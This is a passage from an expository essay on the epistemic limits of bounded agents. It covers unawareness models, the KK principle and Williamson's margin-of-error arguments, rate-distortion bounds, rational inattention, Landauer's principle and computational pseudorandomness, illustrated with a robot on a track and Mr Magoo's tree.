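| AU introspection | An agent unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of $E$ | $U(E) \subseteq U(U(E))$ |

Together they give a short chain:

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega).$$

By AU introspection, an agent that is unaware of an event $E$ is also unaware of $U(E)$. Plausibility, applied to $U(E)$, then implies that the agent does not know $\neg K(U(E))$. By KU introspection $K(U(E))$ is empty, so $\neg K(U(E))$ is the whole of $\Omega$. An agent that is unaware of anything therefore fails to know $\Omega$, the event that is true in every state.

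Necessitation is the assumption that the agent always knows the tautology $\Omega$, so $K(\Omega)=\Omega$. Then $\neg K(\Omega)$ is empty, so $U(E)$ is empty for every $E$, and the agent is never unaware of any event.

Monotonicity is the assumption that if $E \subseteq F$ then $K(E) \subseteq K(F)$, so an agent that knows an event knows whatever follows from it. Every event $F$ lies inside $\Omega$, so $K(F) \subseteq K(\Omega)$. If an agent is unaware of even one event, the state is outside $K(\Omega)$ and therefore outside $K(F)$ for every $F$, so the agent knows nothing.

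Any $K$ built from sets $P(w)$ satisfies both assumptions. Dropping both allows some unawareness. In Dekel and colleagues' example with the same three states, the agent at $c$ knows that the state is $a$ or $c$ but not that it is $a$, $b$ or $c$. They rule this out by assuming a weaker form of necessitation, in which an agent aware of at least one event knows the tautology. An agent unaware of one event is then unaware of every event and knows nothing.

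### Testing the premises

Whether plausibility holds depends on what "unaware" means. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that you knew there were more than four stars in the universe before you read this sentence, though you were probably not attending to it. If being unaware means not attending, knowledge without awareness is common and plausibility is false. Plausibility is much harder to reject when being unaware means lacking the concept, since the doctor of 1948 could not know anything about AIDS as such.

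KU introspection is the condition that an agent cannot know it is unaware of a specific event $E$. If it knew this, it would have to be unaware of $E$, since what is known must be true, but knowing it would also make the agent aware of $E$. The condition applies only to a named event, so an agent may still know that it is unaware of something.

AU introspection causes most of the problems in models built from sets $P(w)$. Dekel and colleagues report a proof by Tim van Zandt that plausibility, monotonicity and a weak requirement that the agent not be wrong about its own knowledge already imply KU introspection. Watson satisfies all four conditions and violates only AU introspection. According to *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), Fukuda has studied models that drop AU introspection. Anyone who uses such a model must accept or explain away cases like Watson's, in which the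 agent is aware of his own unawareness.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, attributes the problem to necessitation instead. He argues that an agent with any unawareness violates necessitation, so this condition cannot count against the state-space model. But the second half of the theorem doesn't use necessitation. If we reject only necessitation and keep the other conditions, an agent still knows nothing whenever it is unaware of something.

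Fritz and Lederman mainly object to an unstated premise, that the conditions hold in every state. A modeller wants predictions about some states, which Fritz and Lederman call real, and includes others only to represent what the agent cannot rule out. Their three-state counterexample can be adapted to Watson. Suppose the model is meant to describe only silent nights, so that $c$ is the only real state. Let Watson be unaware of $\{a\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ in states $a$ and $c$, and aware of everything otherwise. At $c$ he knows neither event and doesn't know that he doesn't know them. The event that he is unaware of either one is $\{a,c\}$, which he neither knows nor is aware of. All three conditions hold at $c$, along with necessitation and monotonicity. They fail at $a$, where he knows $\{a\}$ while being unaware of it, but the model isn't meant to make predictions about $a$.

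Fritz and Lederman argue for including such a state. By AU introspection and plausibility, an unaware agent doesn't know that it doesn't know it is unaware. A model represents ignorance of a claim by including a state in which the claim is false. The model must therefore include a state in which the agent does know that it is unaware, and KU introspection fails in that state.

They also prove a new impossibility result that applies even to a single state. Suppose that awareness of "$E$ and $F$" requires awareness of both $E$ and $F$, and that awareness of "not $E$" requires awareness of $E$. Any event $E$ equals $E \cap \Omega$, so an agent aware of $E$ is aware of $\Omega$, and hence of its negation $\emptyset$. Since $\emptyset$ equals $\emptyset \cap F$ for every event $F$, the agent is aware of every event.

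Fritz and Lederman reject the requirement about conjunctions. In a model made of sets, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" is the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", because both are true in no state. Someone who has the concept of a sheep but not of a black hole can conceive of that event. This answer is consistent, and it lets us keep a single state space for events. It doesn't help model which words or concepts an agent has, because a set of states doesn't include the words used to describe it.

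### Awareness sets and families of state spaces

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already proposed recording the words directly. In their approach, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) gives the formal version, in which each state has an awareness set containing the sentences the agent is aware of there. The agent implicitly knows a sentence if it knows the sentence in the standard sense, and explicitly knows it if the sentence is also in the awareness set. When two sentences are true in exactly the same states, the agent can therefore explicitly know one but not the other, because only one may be in the set.

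*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several state spaces, each with its own vocabulary, some richer than others. A description in a richer space becomes one in a poorer space when we delete the terms the poorer space lacks. The states an agent considers possible may all lie in a poorer space than the true state.

Schipper compares the two approaches using an example with two propositions. A firm is worth \$100 a share. A lawsuit would lower this by \$20 and an innovation would raise it by \$20. The owner has thought of the lawsuit but not the innovation, and a potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Neither knows whether the event they have thought of will happen, but each knows that the other hasn't thought of it. Since each event may or may not happen, there are four full descriptions of the world.

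| Full description | Value | As the buyer would describe it | As the owner would describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| innovation, lawsuit | \$100 | innovation, \$120 | lawsuit, \$80 |
| innovation, no lawsuit | \$120 | innovation, \$120 | no lawsuit, \$100 |
| no innovation, lawsuit | \$80 | no innovation, \$100 | lawsuit, \$80 |
| no innovation, no lawsuit | \$100 | no innovation, \$100 | no lawsuit, \$100 |

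The model with awareness sets uses one space of four states. The buyer's set contains only sentences about the innovation, and the owner's set contains only sentences about the lawsuit. The buyer considers all four states possible, so she implicitly knows that there will or will not be a lawsuit. She doesn't explicitly know this, because the sentence isn't in her awareness set.

The model of Heifetz and colleagues has four spaces, whose vocabularies cover both propositions, only the innovation, only the lawsuit, and neither. The event "there is a lawsuit" contains every description, in any space, that includes a lawsuit, and its negation contains every description that includes the absence of one. The two states the buyer considers possible, "innovation" and "no innovation", belong to neither, so she doesn't know that there is a lawsuit. The event that she doesn't know this can also be described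 only with the word "lawsuit", so her possible states lie outside it too, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know. Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness by these two failures. Only the first occurs with the innovation, since she knows that she doesn't know whether it will happen.

The three 1998 conditions and monotonicity all hold in this model, but the theorem's proof fails at its last step. The negation of an impossible event now contains only the states whose vocabulary can express the event, rather than all states. The argument therefore shows only that an agent unaware of $E$ doesn't know the tautologies about $E$, as we would expect.

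The buyer thinks a share of the firm is worth \$100 or \$120, and the owner thinks it is worth \$100 or \$80, so neither expects to lose by trading at \$100. Standard theorems rule out trade based only on differences in information when agents share a prior and their rationality is common knowledge. Heifetz and colleagues show that unawareness makes such trade possible even for agents who otherwise meet strong conditions on knowledge.

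Halpern and Rêgo showed that the multi-space model is equivalent to a special case of awareness sets. In this case, an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic proposition in it, and the agent always knows what it is aware of. Schipper prefers the multi-space model because he finds implicit knowledge hard to interpret. He compares it to Newton saying that he knew the theory of relativity but was unfortunately not aware of it. He concedes that this criticism is a little unfair, since Fagin and Halpern also wanted to model agents that fail to draw logical consequences, and implicit knowledge makes more sense for such agents.

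The buyer could not write down either model in full, because both contain the word "lawsuit". The multi-space model does include her own model, which consists of the space with only the innovation and the space with nothing. Describing exactly which concepts an agent lacks still requires an observer with a larger vocabulary, who may lack other concepts.

### Suspecting that something is missing

A family doctor may know that specialists have thought of treatments she hasn't, without being able to name one. To express this, Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, added quantifiers to Fagin and Halpern's logic, so that an agent can know that there is some sentence of which it is unaware. In their first version, an agent unaware of some sentence always knew that it was unaware of something, so it could never be unsure whether its vocabulary was complete. The 2009 version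 allows this uncertainty by giving different states different languages.

Fritz and Lederman model this in a single space with four states. In state 1 the agent considers all four possible, and in any other state it knows which state it is in. In state 1 it can't conceive of any difference between states 2, 3 and 4. In state 2 it can't conceive of the difference between 3 and 4, in state 3 between 2 and 4, and in state 4 between 2 and 3. The agent lacks some concept in every state, so in state 1 it knows that it lacks one. But there is no event that it is unaware of in all four states, so in state 1 there is no particular event that it knows it is unaware of.

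In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) model an agent that knows it may be unaware of some consequences. They give it a placeholder, $x_0$, for any consequence it doesn't know about. Suppose there are two possible actions and two known consequences. Each action may lead to either known consequence or to $x_0$. A state specifies what each action leads to, so there are $3^2 = 9$ states, four of which don't include $x_0$. If the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it acts as if it assigned a probability to every state and a utility to $x_0$. A low utility for $x_0$ represents fear of the unknown, and a high one represents excitement about it.

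They illustrate this with a voyage from Spain to India. On the familiar route round the Cape, the ship either arrives or sinks. Sailing west could also lead to an outcome nobody has imagined, $x_0$. Suppose that arriving has utility 1, sinking has utility 0 and $x_0$ has utility $u$. The familiar route succeeds with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8. Sailing west leads to India with probability 0.6, to sinking with probability 0.1 and to $x_0$ with probability 0.3, so its expected utility is $0.6 + 0.3u$. A captain should sail west only if $u$ is above two thirds.

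When the agent discovers a new consequence, the nine states become sixteen. Karni and Vierø's axioms preserve relative probabilities, so if one fully described state was twice as likely as another before the discovery, it remains so afterwards. The same is true of the states that involved $x_0$, each of which may now split into several. But the axioms don't fix the total probability of the unknown. It may fall, as when explorers mapped a new land and left fewer to find, or rise, as when the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up questions that nobody had been able to ask. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to decisions over many periods.

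The theory thus lets an agent act on a suspicion but doesn't determine how strong that suspicion should be. Bayes' rule doesn't determine this either, because the hypothesis "none of the above" doesn't imply a particular probability for any evidence. The captain's 0.3 measures how willing he is to bet on a surprise. Past surprises may make that figure reasonable, but only if the future resembles the past in this respect.

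### The April 2026 result

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues that a rational agent cannot know whether it knows everything. He makes two assumptions. One is monotonicity, and the other is truth, $K(E) \subseteq E$, which means that an agent knows only what is the case. He doesn't assume necessitation, so there may be states outside $K(\Omega)$. His main theorem is

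$$K(\neg K(\Omega)) = \emptyset.$$

By truth, $K(\neg K(\Omega))$ lies inside $\neg K(\Omega)$. By monotonicity, it also lies inside $K(\Omega)$, because $\neg K(\Omega)$ is a subset of $\Omega$. No state is in both $K(\Omega)$ and $\neg K(\Omega)$, so $K(\neg K(\Omega))$ is empty. This is Fitch's argument that nobody can know a truth of the form "$p$, and I don't know that $p$", with a tautology in place of $p$.

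Rathke treats $K(\Omega)=\Omega$ as the case in which the agent knows everything. If the agent later comes to know an event that lies wholly outside its earlier $K(\Omega)$, it can then know that it didn't know everything before. But the theorem also applies to its new knowledge, so it still can't know that anything is missing now.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish the claim about whether the agent knows everything. It rules out knowing that $K(\Omega)$ fails, but the agent may still know that $K(\Omega)$ holds. If necessitation is true, then $K(K(\Omega)) = K(\Omega) = \Omega$, so the agent knows this in every state. Rathke replies in effect that the agent can't tell whether necessitation is true, because $K(\neg K(\Omega))$ is empty either way. But $K(K(\Omega))$ equals $\Omega$ only if necessitation is true.

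An agent can also know $\Omega$ without knowing everything. Someone who has not seen how a coin landed knows that it landed heads or tails, so $K(\Omega)=\Omega$. She doesn't know that it landed heads, and she knows that she doesn't know. So she knows, in the ordinary sense, that she doesn't know everything, and she satisfies both of Rathke's assumptions. Where $K(\Omega)$ does fail, monotonicity implies that the agent knows nothing, as in the 1998 theorem, so it doesn't know that $K(\Omega)$ fails either.

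Both assumptions are necessary. The counterexamples use two states, 1 and 2, with $K(\Omega)=\{1\}$, so $\neg K(\Omega)=\{2\}$. Without monotonicity, we can set $K(\{2\})=\{2\}$, and at state 2 the agent knows that it doesn't know the tautology. Without truth, we can set $K(\{2\})=\{1\}$, and at state 1 the agent is wrongly convinced that it doesn't know the tautology. Halpern and Rêgo's logics also differ on the related question of whether an agent can tell that it lacks some concept. It always can in the earlier logic, but it may be in doubt in the later one. The 2026 theorem therefore applies to one way of modelling knowledge, and doesn't show that every finite agent is unable to know that it is missing something.

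### Levels of knowledge about knowledge

An agent with all the concepts it needs may still fail to follow a sentence such as "she knows that I know that she knows". Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, model this as a numerical limit on modal depth, the number of layers of "knows" in a sentence. "It is raining" has depth 0, "Ann knows that it is raining" has depth 1, and "Bob knows that Ann knows that it is raining" has depth 2. Each agent has a depth in each state, and it knows a sentence $\varphi$ if it knows $\varphi$ in the standard sense and its depth is at least that of $\varphi$. The limit works like an awareness set that contains every sentence up to the agent's depth.

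The muddy children puzzle illustrates the effect of a limit on depth. In a group of children, $k$ have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if she is muddy. If only one is, she sees no mud and answers the first time. If two are, each sees one muddy child, who would answer the first time if she were the only one. When nobody does, each realises that the other must also see mud, and both answer the second time. With no limit on depth, the $k$ muddy children answer at the $k$th question.

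In Arthaud and Rinard's logic, taking in an announcement reduces an agent's depth by the announcement's depth. The father's statement is only about mud, so it leaves the children's depth unchanged. Each round of silence amounts to an announcement that nobody knows yet, which reduces their depth by one, and there are $k-1$ such rounds. Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child who solves the puzzle must have a depth of at least $k-1$ and must know that she does, because otherwise she can't be sure which announcements she has taken in. Her own depth doesn't guarantee success, because her reasoning also depends on what the other children can work out. Their sufficient condition therefore also requires her to know that another child has a depth of at least $k-2$, and to know similar facts about what that child knows of the rest.

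The limit restricts only how deeply "knows" can be nested. Each child still knows every logical consequence, up to her depth, of what she knows. Even a child of depth 0 knows every tautology about mud, including those too long to read in a lifetime.

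## Limits on resolution: states an agent cannot tell apart

An agent can have every concept it needs and still be unable to tell where it is. Before the robot on the eight-cell track moves, its only information about its position comes from a sensor that shows which half of the track it is in.

### Partitions and coarse-graining

A sensor like this divides the possible states into a partition, which is a set of blocks that don't overlap and together include every state. Two states belong to the same block if they give the same reading. The robot's partition has two blocks, $\{1,2,3,4\}$ and $\{5,6,7,8\}$. A sensor that showed the exact cell would produce eight blocks. An agent may also fail to tell two states apart because it can't compute the difference fast enough, which is a limit on computation.

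In the economists' model of knowledge, the robot knows an event if the event holds throughout the robot's current block. Let $E$ be the event that the robot is somewhere in cells 1 to 6. In cell 3 the robot knows $E$, because the whole left block lies inside $E$. In cell 5, $E$ is true but the robot doesn't know it, because the sensor would give the same reading in cells 7 and 8, where $E$ is false. So the set of cells in which the robot knows $E$ is $K(E)=\{1,2,3,4\}$.

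This set is a block, so the robot knows $K(E)$ in exactly the same cells, and $K(K(E))=K(E)$. The equation holds for every event and every partition, because $K(E)$ consists of the blocks inside $E$, and each of those blocks also lies inside $K(E)$. The states outside $K(E)$ make up whole blocks too, so an agent that doesn't know $E$ knows that it doesn't. Coarseness alone therefore doesn't limit self-knowledge. Even an agent with a single block, which knows only what is true in every state, has perfect knowledge of what it knows. The robot doesn't need a concept of knowledge for this, because "knows" here refers only to what its reading rules out.

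Coarse-graining a world means describing it only by its blocks, and this makes prediction worse. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in any of cells 1 to 4 and moves right at every step. Its motion is deterministic, but the first move changes the coarse reading with probability 1/4. If the reading stays the same, the robot must now be in cell 2, 3 or 4, so the next move changes it with probability 1/3, the one after with probability 1/2, and the fourth with certainty. The current block doesn't determine these probabilities, because they also depend on how long the robot has been there. Past readings can be ignored only if every state in a block has the same probability of leading to each of the other blocks. The left half doesn't meet this condition, because only cell 4 leads out of it.

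### When "cannot tell apart" is not transitive

If A shares a block of a partition with B, and B with C, then A shares it with C. Looking alike is not transitive in this way, so no partition can represent it. Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, imagines a long line of people standing some distance away, arranged from tallest to shortest. You can't see any difference in height between neighbours, but you can easily see that the first person is taller than the last. So there must be three people A, B and C such that A looks as tall as B, and B as tall as C, but A looks taller than C.

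In epistemic logic, the set of worlds an agent considers possible in one world can partly overlap the set it considers possible in another. World $x$ is accessible from world $w$ if everything the agent knows in $w$ is true in $x$. The KK principle, that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it, corresponds to the transitivity of this relation.

Williamson's model is an unmarked clock face with one hand, seen from a distance. Suppose the clock has 60 positions and you can tell where the hand is to within two positions either way. When it points at 20, you know that it is between 18 and 22. If it pointed at 22, you would know only that it was between 20 and 24. At 20 you can't rule out 22, so you don't know that you know the hand is between 18 and 22. The narrowest range that you know you know is 16 to 24, and another layer of knowledge widens it to 14 to 26.

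### The tree argument

Williamson's best-known argument against KK, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), doesn't depend on a particular model. Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can't judge its height to the inch, but he can see that it isn't 3 or 6,000 inches tall. In *Mr. Magoo's Mistake* (2008), Sharon and Spectre identify the premises below. $K$ now means "Magoo knows that" and $p_i$ means "the tree is $i$ inches tall".

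| Premise | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Known margin | For every $i$, Magoo knows that if the tree is $i+1$ inches tall, he doesn't know that it isn't $i$ inches tall | $K(p_{i+1} \to \neg K \neg p_i)$ |
| KK | If he knows something, he knows that he knows it | $Kq \to KKq$ |
| Closure | He knows whatever follows from what he knows | if $Kq$ and $K(q \to r)$, then $Kr$ |
| Truth | Whatever he knows is true | $Kq \to q$ |
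| Starting point | He knows that the tree isn't 3 inches tall | $K\neg p_3$ |

The known-margin premise rests on Magoo's awareness of his poor eyesight. Anyone who could see that a 667-inch tree wasn't 666 inches tall would have far better eyes than his. In contrapositive form, the premise is that Magoo knows this conditional: if he knows the tree isn't $i$ inches tall, then it isn't $i+1$ inches tall either.

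Magoo knows that the tree isn't 3 inches tall. By KK, he knows that he knows this. By the known margin, he also knows that if he knows the tree isn't 3 inches tall, then it isn't 4 inches tall. By closure, he therefore knows that it isn't 4 inches tall. He can apply KK to this and repeat the argument for 5 inches, then 6. After 663 rounds he knows that the tree isn't 666 inches tall. This is a contradiction, because the tree is 666 inches tall and what he knows must be true.

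Williamson rejects KK, so the argument stops at the first height that Magoo can exclude without knowing that he can. Closure may seem easier to reject, since nobody carries out 663 deductions while looking at a tree, but Williamson replies that if even an ideal reasoner can violate KK, we can hardly hope to do better. He also points out that cases where an agent cannot tell things apart count against a weaker principle, that whoever knows something is in a position to know that they know it.

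### Which premise to reject

According to *Higher order ignorance inside the margins* (Carter, 2018), several philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco, have argued that giving up KK would undermine explanations in game theory, computer science and the study of conversation. Defenders of KK usually reject the known margin instead, though for different reasons.

Sharon and Spectre object that the premise is too general. Suppose Magoo has measured the tree and knows that it is 666 inches tall. By closure, he knows that it isn't 665. But the margin premise implies that if the tree is 666 inches tall, he doesn't know that it isn't 665, so he could never know the height of any tree, even with a tape measure. Sharon and Spectre therefore restrict the premise to what Magoo knows just by looking. He can still see that the tree isn't 3 inches tall and infer that it isn't 4. But the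 restricted premise doesn't apply to that conclusion, because he reached it partly by inference, and so the argument ends after one round.

Williamson could restore the contradiction by extending the premise to cover anything Magoo infers from what he sees. Sharon and Spectre consider this version contrived, because the limits of Magoo's eyesight support only a claim about eyesight. Their objection seems fair as a point about the burden of proof, but their own version oddly implies that if 640 inches is the greatest height below the true one that Magoo can exclude by looking, he can exclude 641 by reflecting on how poor his eyesight is.

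Baltag and van Benthem, in *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*, argue that the margin premise fails after a single observation, even without any inference from one height to the next. Suppose a tree is 666 inches tall, and Magoo estimates its height at 665 inches, knowing that his estimates are accurate to within 25 inches. He then knows that the tree is between 640 and 690 inches tall, so he knows that it isn't 691. But 691 is only 25 inches from the true height, so under a margin premise of 25 inches he couldn't know this. Baltag and van Benthem call the mistake the "Centering Fallacy" because the premise assumes that the true value lies in the middle of the range the observer can't exclude.

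They accept the weaker principle that Magoo can't distinguish heights within 25 inches of each other by direct comparison, though he may still do so indirectly. In the line of people, A and B look equally tall, but A looks taller than C and B doesn't, so Magoo can infer that A and B differ. Repeated measurement has a similar effect. If a scale is accurate to within 0.1 kg and shows 82.0 kg and then 82.1 kg, the weight must lie between 82.0 and 82.1 kg, a range half as wide as either reading gives alone.

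The robot example shows why this reply saves KK. If we replace the robot's sensor with one that reports either the correct cell or a neighbouring one, the reading 4 can occur in cells 3, 4 and 5, and the reading 5 in cells 4, 5 and 6, so these sets of cells overlap. But the complete state includes the reading as well as the cell. If we group complete states by their reading, the blocks don't overlap, and KK holds as it did for the original sensor. A robot in cell 5 with the reading 4 knows that it isn't in cell 6, even though its sensor can give the same reading in cells 5 and 6.

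Cohen (2023) argues in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* that margin principles describe what an agent learns from one inexact perception, not everything it knows.

Stalnaker and Greco reach the same rejection from a general account of knowledge. Both start from the idea that a state carries the information that $p$ if $p$ is normally true when a system is in that state. In Carter's formulation of Greco's account, a person in cognitive state $C$ knows that $p$ when conditions are in fact normal and, normally, if she is in $C$, then $p$ is true. Suppose she is in a state that normally occurs only when the temperature is between 65 and 75 degrees. If conditions are normal and the temperature is 75, she knows that it isn't 76. The known margin therefore fails at the edge of the range, while closure and truth still hold. KK follows if whatever is normal is normally normal.

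Carter doubts that last assumption. His example is Jaime, who normally gets home between 5 and 6 o'clock. Any time in that hour is normal, and she normally doesn't come within five minutes of being abnormally late. So if she arrived at 5:59, an arrival at 6:01 would not have been abnormal. But as things actually stand, 6:01 is abnormal. What counts as normal therefore shifts with her arrival time, and the same kind of shift in the temperature example produces a person who knows something without knowing that she knows it.

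How damaging this is depends on what fixes the normal range. Jaime's habits shift with her behaviour, but a thermometer's specification stays the same even when the temperature is near its limit. The robot's designer could likewise define a normal start as one in the left half of the track. On Greco's account, a robot that started there and has parked in state $d$ knows that it is in cell 7, and knows that it knows, although it can't check where it started. Anyone who thinks that knowledge requires the means to justify a claim will object that this account attributes knowledge too readily.

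### Williamson's counter-argument

Baltag and van Benthem report that Williamson has replied to the argument from readings by distinguishing measurement from ordinary perception. Measurements are imprecise, but we may know their limits exactly, whereas in ordinary perception our knowledge of our own limits is inexact too. Baltag and van Benthem see no sharp boundary between the two, since a glance at a tree already involves some comparison with remembered trees.

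In his work on the clock, Williamson also tries to show that KK fails in much richer models than the simple one, including models in which observers differ in how well they see. He considers worlds that differ only by a rotation of the whole situation. He assumes that rotating two worlds together never changes whether one is accessible from the other, and that if a rotated world is accessible, every less rotated one is too. Suppose the observer can't exclude a world rotated by one degree. By symmetry, an observer in that world couldn't exclude one rotated by two degrees, and so on round the circle. If accessibility were transitive, as KK requires, the first observer couldn't exclude any position of the hand, and would know nothing about where it points.

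The argument is valid, but a defender of KK can dispute the first degree. Rotating the whole situation also changes how the hand looks. An observer who knew exactly how it looked could rule out the rotated world and still be unsure where the hand was. The dispute depends largely on whether observers know their own impressions exactly.

Tarnowski (2026), in *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows*, takes an intermediate position. He accepts that Magoo can know the limits of his eyesight, and that this refutes KK, but he denies that similar margins of error apply to our knowledge of our own beliefs. On the account he defends, you find out whether you believe that it is raining by considering the weather, not by inspecting your mind with an inner sense that might be imprecise. You could then always know what you believe without always knowing whether your belief is knowledge.

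The defenders of KK have the better case for a bounded agent as defined at the start. Such an agent has discrete internal states, and its update rule and policy respond to the exact state it is in. Grouping all complete situations by the agent's internal state therefore gives a partition, however noisy the sensors are. If an agent knows whatever is true in every situation compatible with its internal state, KK holds for every agent of this kind. KK can still fail if knowledge requires something more, or if the agent has to measure its own state with an inexact instrument, which is a problem of self-description.

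### How much a few bits can resolve

None of these arguments gives a figure for how fine an agent's resolution can be. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory does. The rate $R$ is the mutual information between a true value and the agent's estimate of it, which is the average number of bits by which the estimate reduces uncertainty about the value. The distortion $D$ is the average error that remains, here the mean squared error. For a quantity with a normal (Gaussian) distribution and variance $\sigma^2$, the smallest possible distortion is

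$$D = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2R}.$$

No agent can do better, because its estimate can reduce the uncertainty about the value by at most $R$ bits. That uncertainty is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ bits before the estimate and at most $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi eD)$ afterwards, since the normal distribution has the greatest uncertainty for a given variance. The reduction is therefore at least $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$ bits, so $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/D) \le R$, which rearranges to $D \ge \sigma^2 2^{-2R}$.

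With $R = 3$ bits, $D$ is 1/64 of the variance, so the typical error is one eighth of the standard deviation. If tree heights have a standard deviation of 80 inches, Magoo's typical error with three bits is 10 inches. He would need about 6.3 bits to reduce it to one inch.

An agent with eight internal states can't quite reach Shannon's limit if it encodes one tree at a time. The best partition of the heights into eight blocks leaves an error of about 0.035 of the variance, or roughly 15 inches. To approach the limit, the agent would have to encode many trees together. A limit of three bits of information is thus more permissive than a limit of eight states, and results about one don't automatically apply to the other.

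### Choosing what to observe

In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims set out in 2003, the agent chooses its own partition, whereas the robot's designer fixed the robot's partition in advance. Sims wanted to explain why people respond slowly and erratically to freely available information. His agent can observe anything in any detail, as long as the total mutual information between the world and its actions stays below a fixed capacity, so it has to decide which distinctions are worth making.

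If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell and earns a reward only in cell 7, its left-right sensor is a poor choice, even though it supplies one bit per reading. A sensor that shows only whether the robot is in cell 7 supplies about 0.54 bits, because it nearly always gives the same answer, but it lets a robot that starts further left drive right until it reaches cell 7 and stop there, without any memory.

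The best way for an agent to divide its bits depends as much on the stakes as on the uncertainty. Suppose a shopkeeper has to estimate two independent normal quantities, each with variance 1, and errors in the first add 16 times as much to her loss as errors in the second. If she has three bits, the best division is 2.5 bits for the first and 0.5 for the second, with an expected loss of $16/32 + 1/2 = 1$. Dividing the bits equally would more than double the loss, to 2.125. If she has two bits or fewer, she should ignore the second quantity.

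When information has a price $\lambda$ per unit instead of a fixed limit, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the agent should choose action $a$ in state $x$ with probability

$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,x)/\lambda}},$$

where $u(a,x)$ is the benefit of the action and $P(a)$ is how often the agent chooses it overall. If information is very expensive, the agent ignores the state and does whatever is best on average. If it is cheap, the agent almost always picks the best action. In between, it makes mistakes, but expensive ones are rarer than cheap ones.

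Capacity-limited reinforcement learning applies the same idea to agents that act repeatedly. It replaces the immediate benefit of an action with its expected future reward, and penalizes mutual information between states and actions. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, each with a different correct action that earns 1 point, while the others earn nothing. An agent that ignores the situation averages 0.25. One bit of information raises the highest possible average to 0.81. An agent with only two internal states can't reach that figure, because it has at most two different responses and so averages no more than 0.5. An agent could reach 0.81 with, for example, a four-reading sensor that is right 81 per cent of the time and gives each of the three wrong readings equally often. These errors reduce the information the sensor conveys to one bit on average.

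A similar law applies to memory for the past. In Wen, Precup and colleagues' tracking problem, the division by four for each extra bit is the factor $2^{-2R}$ in the Gaussian formula.

### The energy cost of a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit at temperature $T$ must release at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure turns two possible states of a memory into one, and the entropy the memory loses must go into its surroundings. The robot erases information whenever its sensor reads "left", because its program then sends all four memory states to $a$. If the four were equally likely beforehand, this step erases two bits and must release at least about $6 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature.

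Fields applies the same minimum to acquiring and recording a bit. This is stricter than Landauer's principle, since a device with blank memory can in theory record a measurement without using that much energy. But a finite memory eventually fills up, and the agent must then erase an old bit for every new one it records, so the two versions give the same bound in the long run.

The bound is far too low to limit any practical agent. One joule is enough to erase more than $10^{20}$ bits at body temperature. Moving a bit between a computer's processor and its main memory takes a few picojoules, around a billion times the minimum. Fields observes that the energy required is so small compared with everyday energies that classical physics could treat the observer as detached from the world, with no effect on what it observed.

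Greater precision adds little to the minimum energy. By the Gaussian formula, making the typical error a million times smaller takes only about 20 more bits, which adds $6 \times 10^{-20}$ joules. Thermal noise, imperfect parts and the time needed for repeated readings limit a real instrument long before that energy matters.

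## Limits on computation: what counts as random or structured for a given observer

An agent can receive every bit of a message exactly and still find no pattern in it, because finding one would take too long. Cryptographers exploit this with pseudorandom generators, which are fast programs that stretch a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. The seed determines the whole output, so at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of that length can occur, yet no feasible test can distinguish the output from a million coin flips.

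A test here is a program $D$ that reads a string and answers 0 or 1. Let $s$ be a random seed of $k$ bits and $u$ a truly random string as long as the output. $G$ is a pseudorandom generator if, for every test that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$), the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\right|$$

shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every constant $c$. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to saying that no fast program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

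An unbounded observer could try all $2^{256}$ seeds of a pseudorandom generator, find the one that matches the first few hundred bits of output, and predict the rest without error. The output contains 256 bits of information for that observer, but almost a million bits of noise for a bounded one. Ordinary software relies on pseudorandom numbers being indistinguishable from random ones to a bounded observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program. If it ran measurably slower on pseudorandom numbers than on truly random ones, its running time would distinguish them.

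### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the observer's limits part of the definition of information. They start with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Each rule $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input ($\varnothing$), and returns probabilities for an unknown $y$. The observer's uncertainty is the average log loss of the best rule in the set, and the information that $X$ provides about $Y$ is the amount by which it reduces this loss:

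$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],\qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

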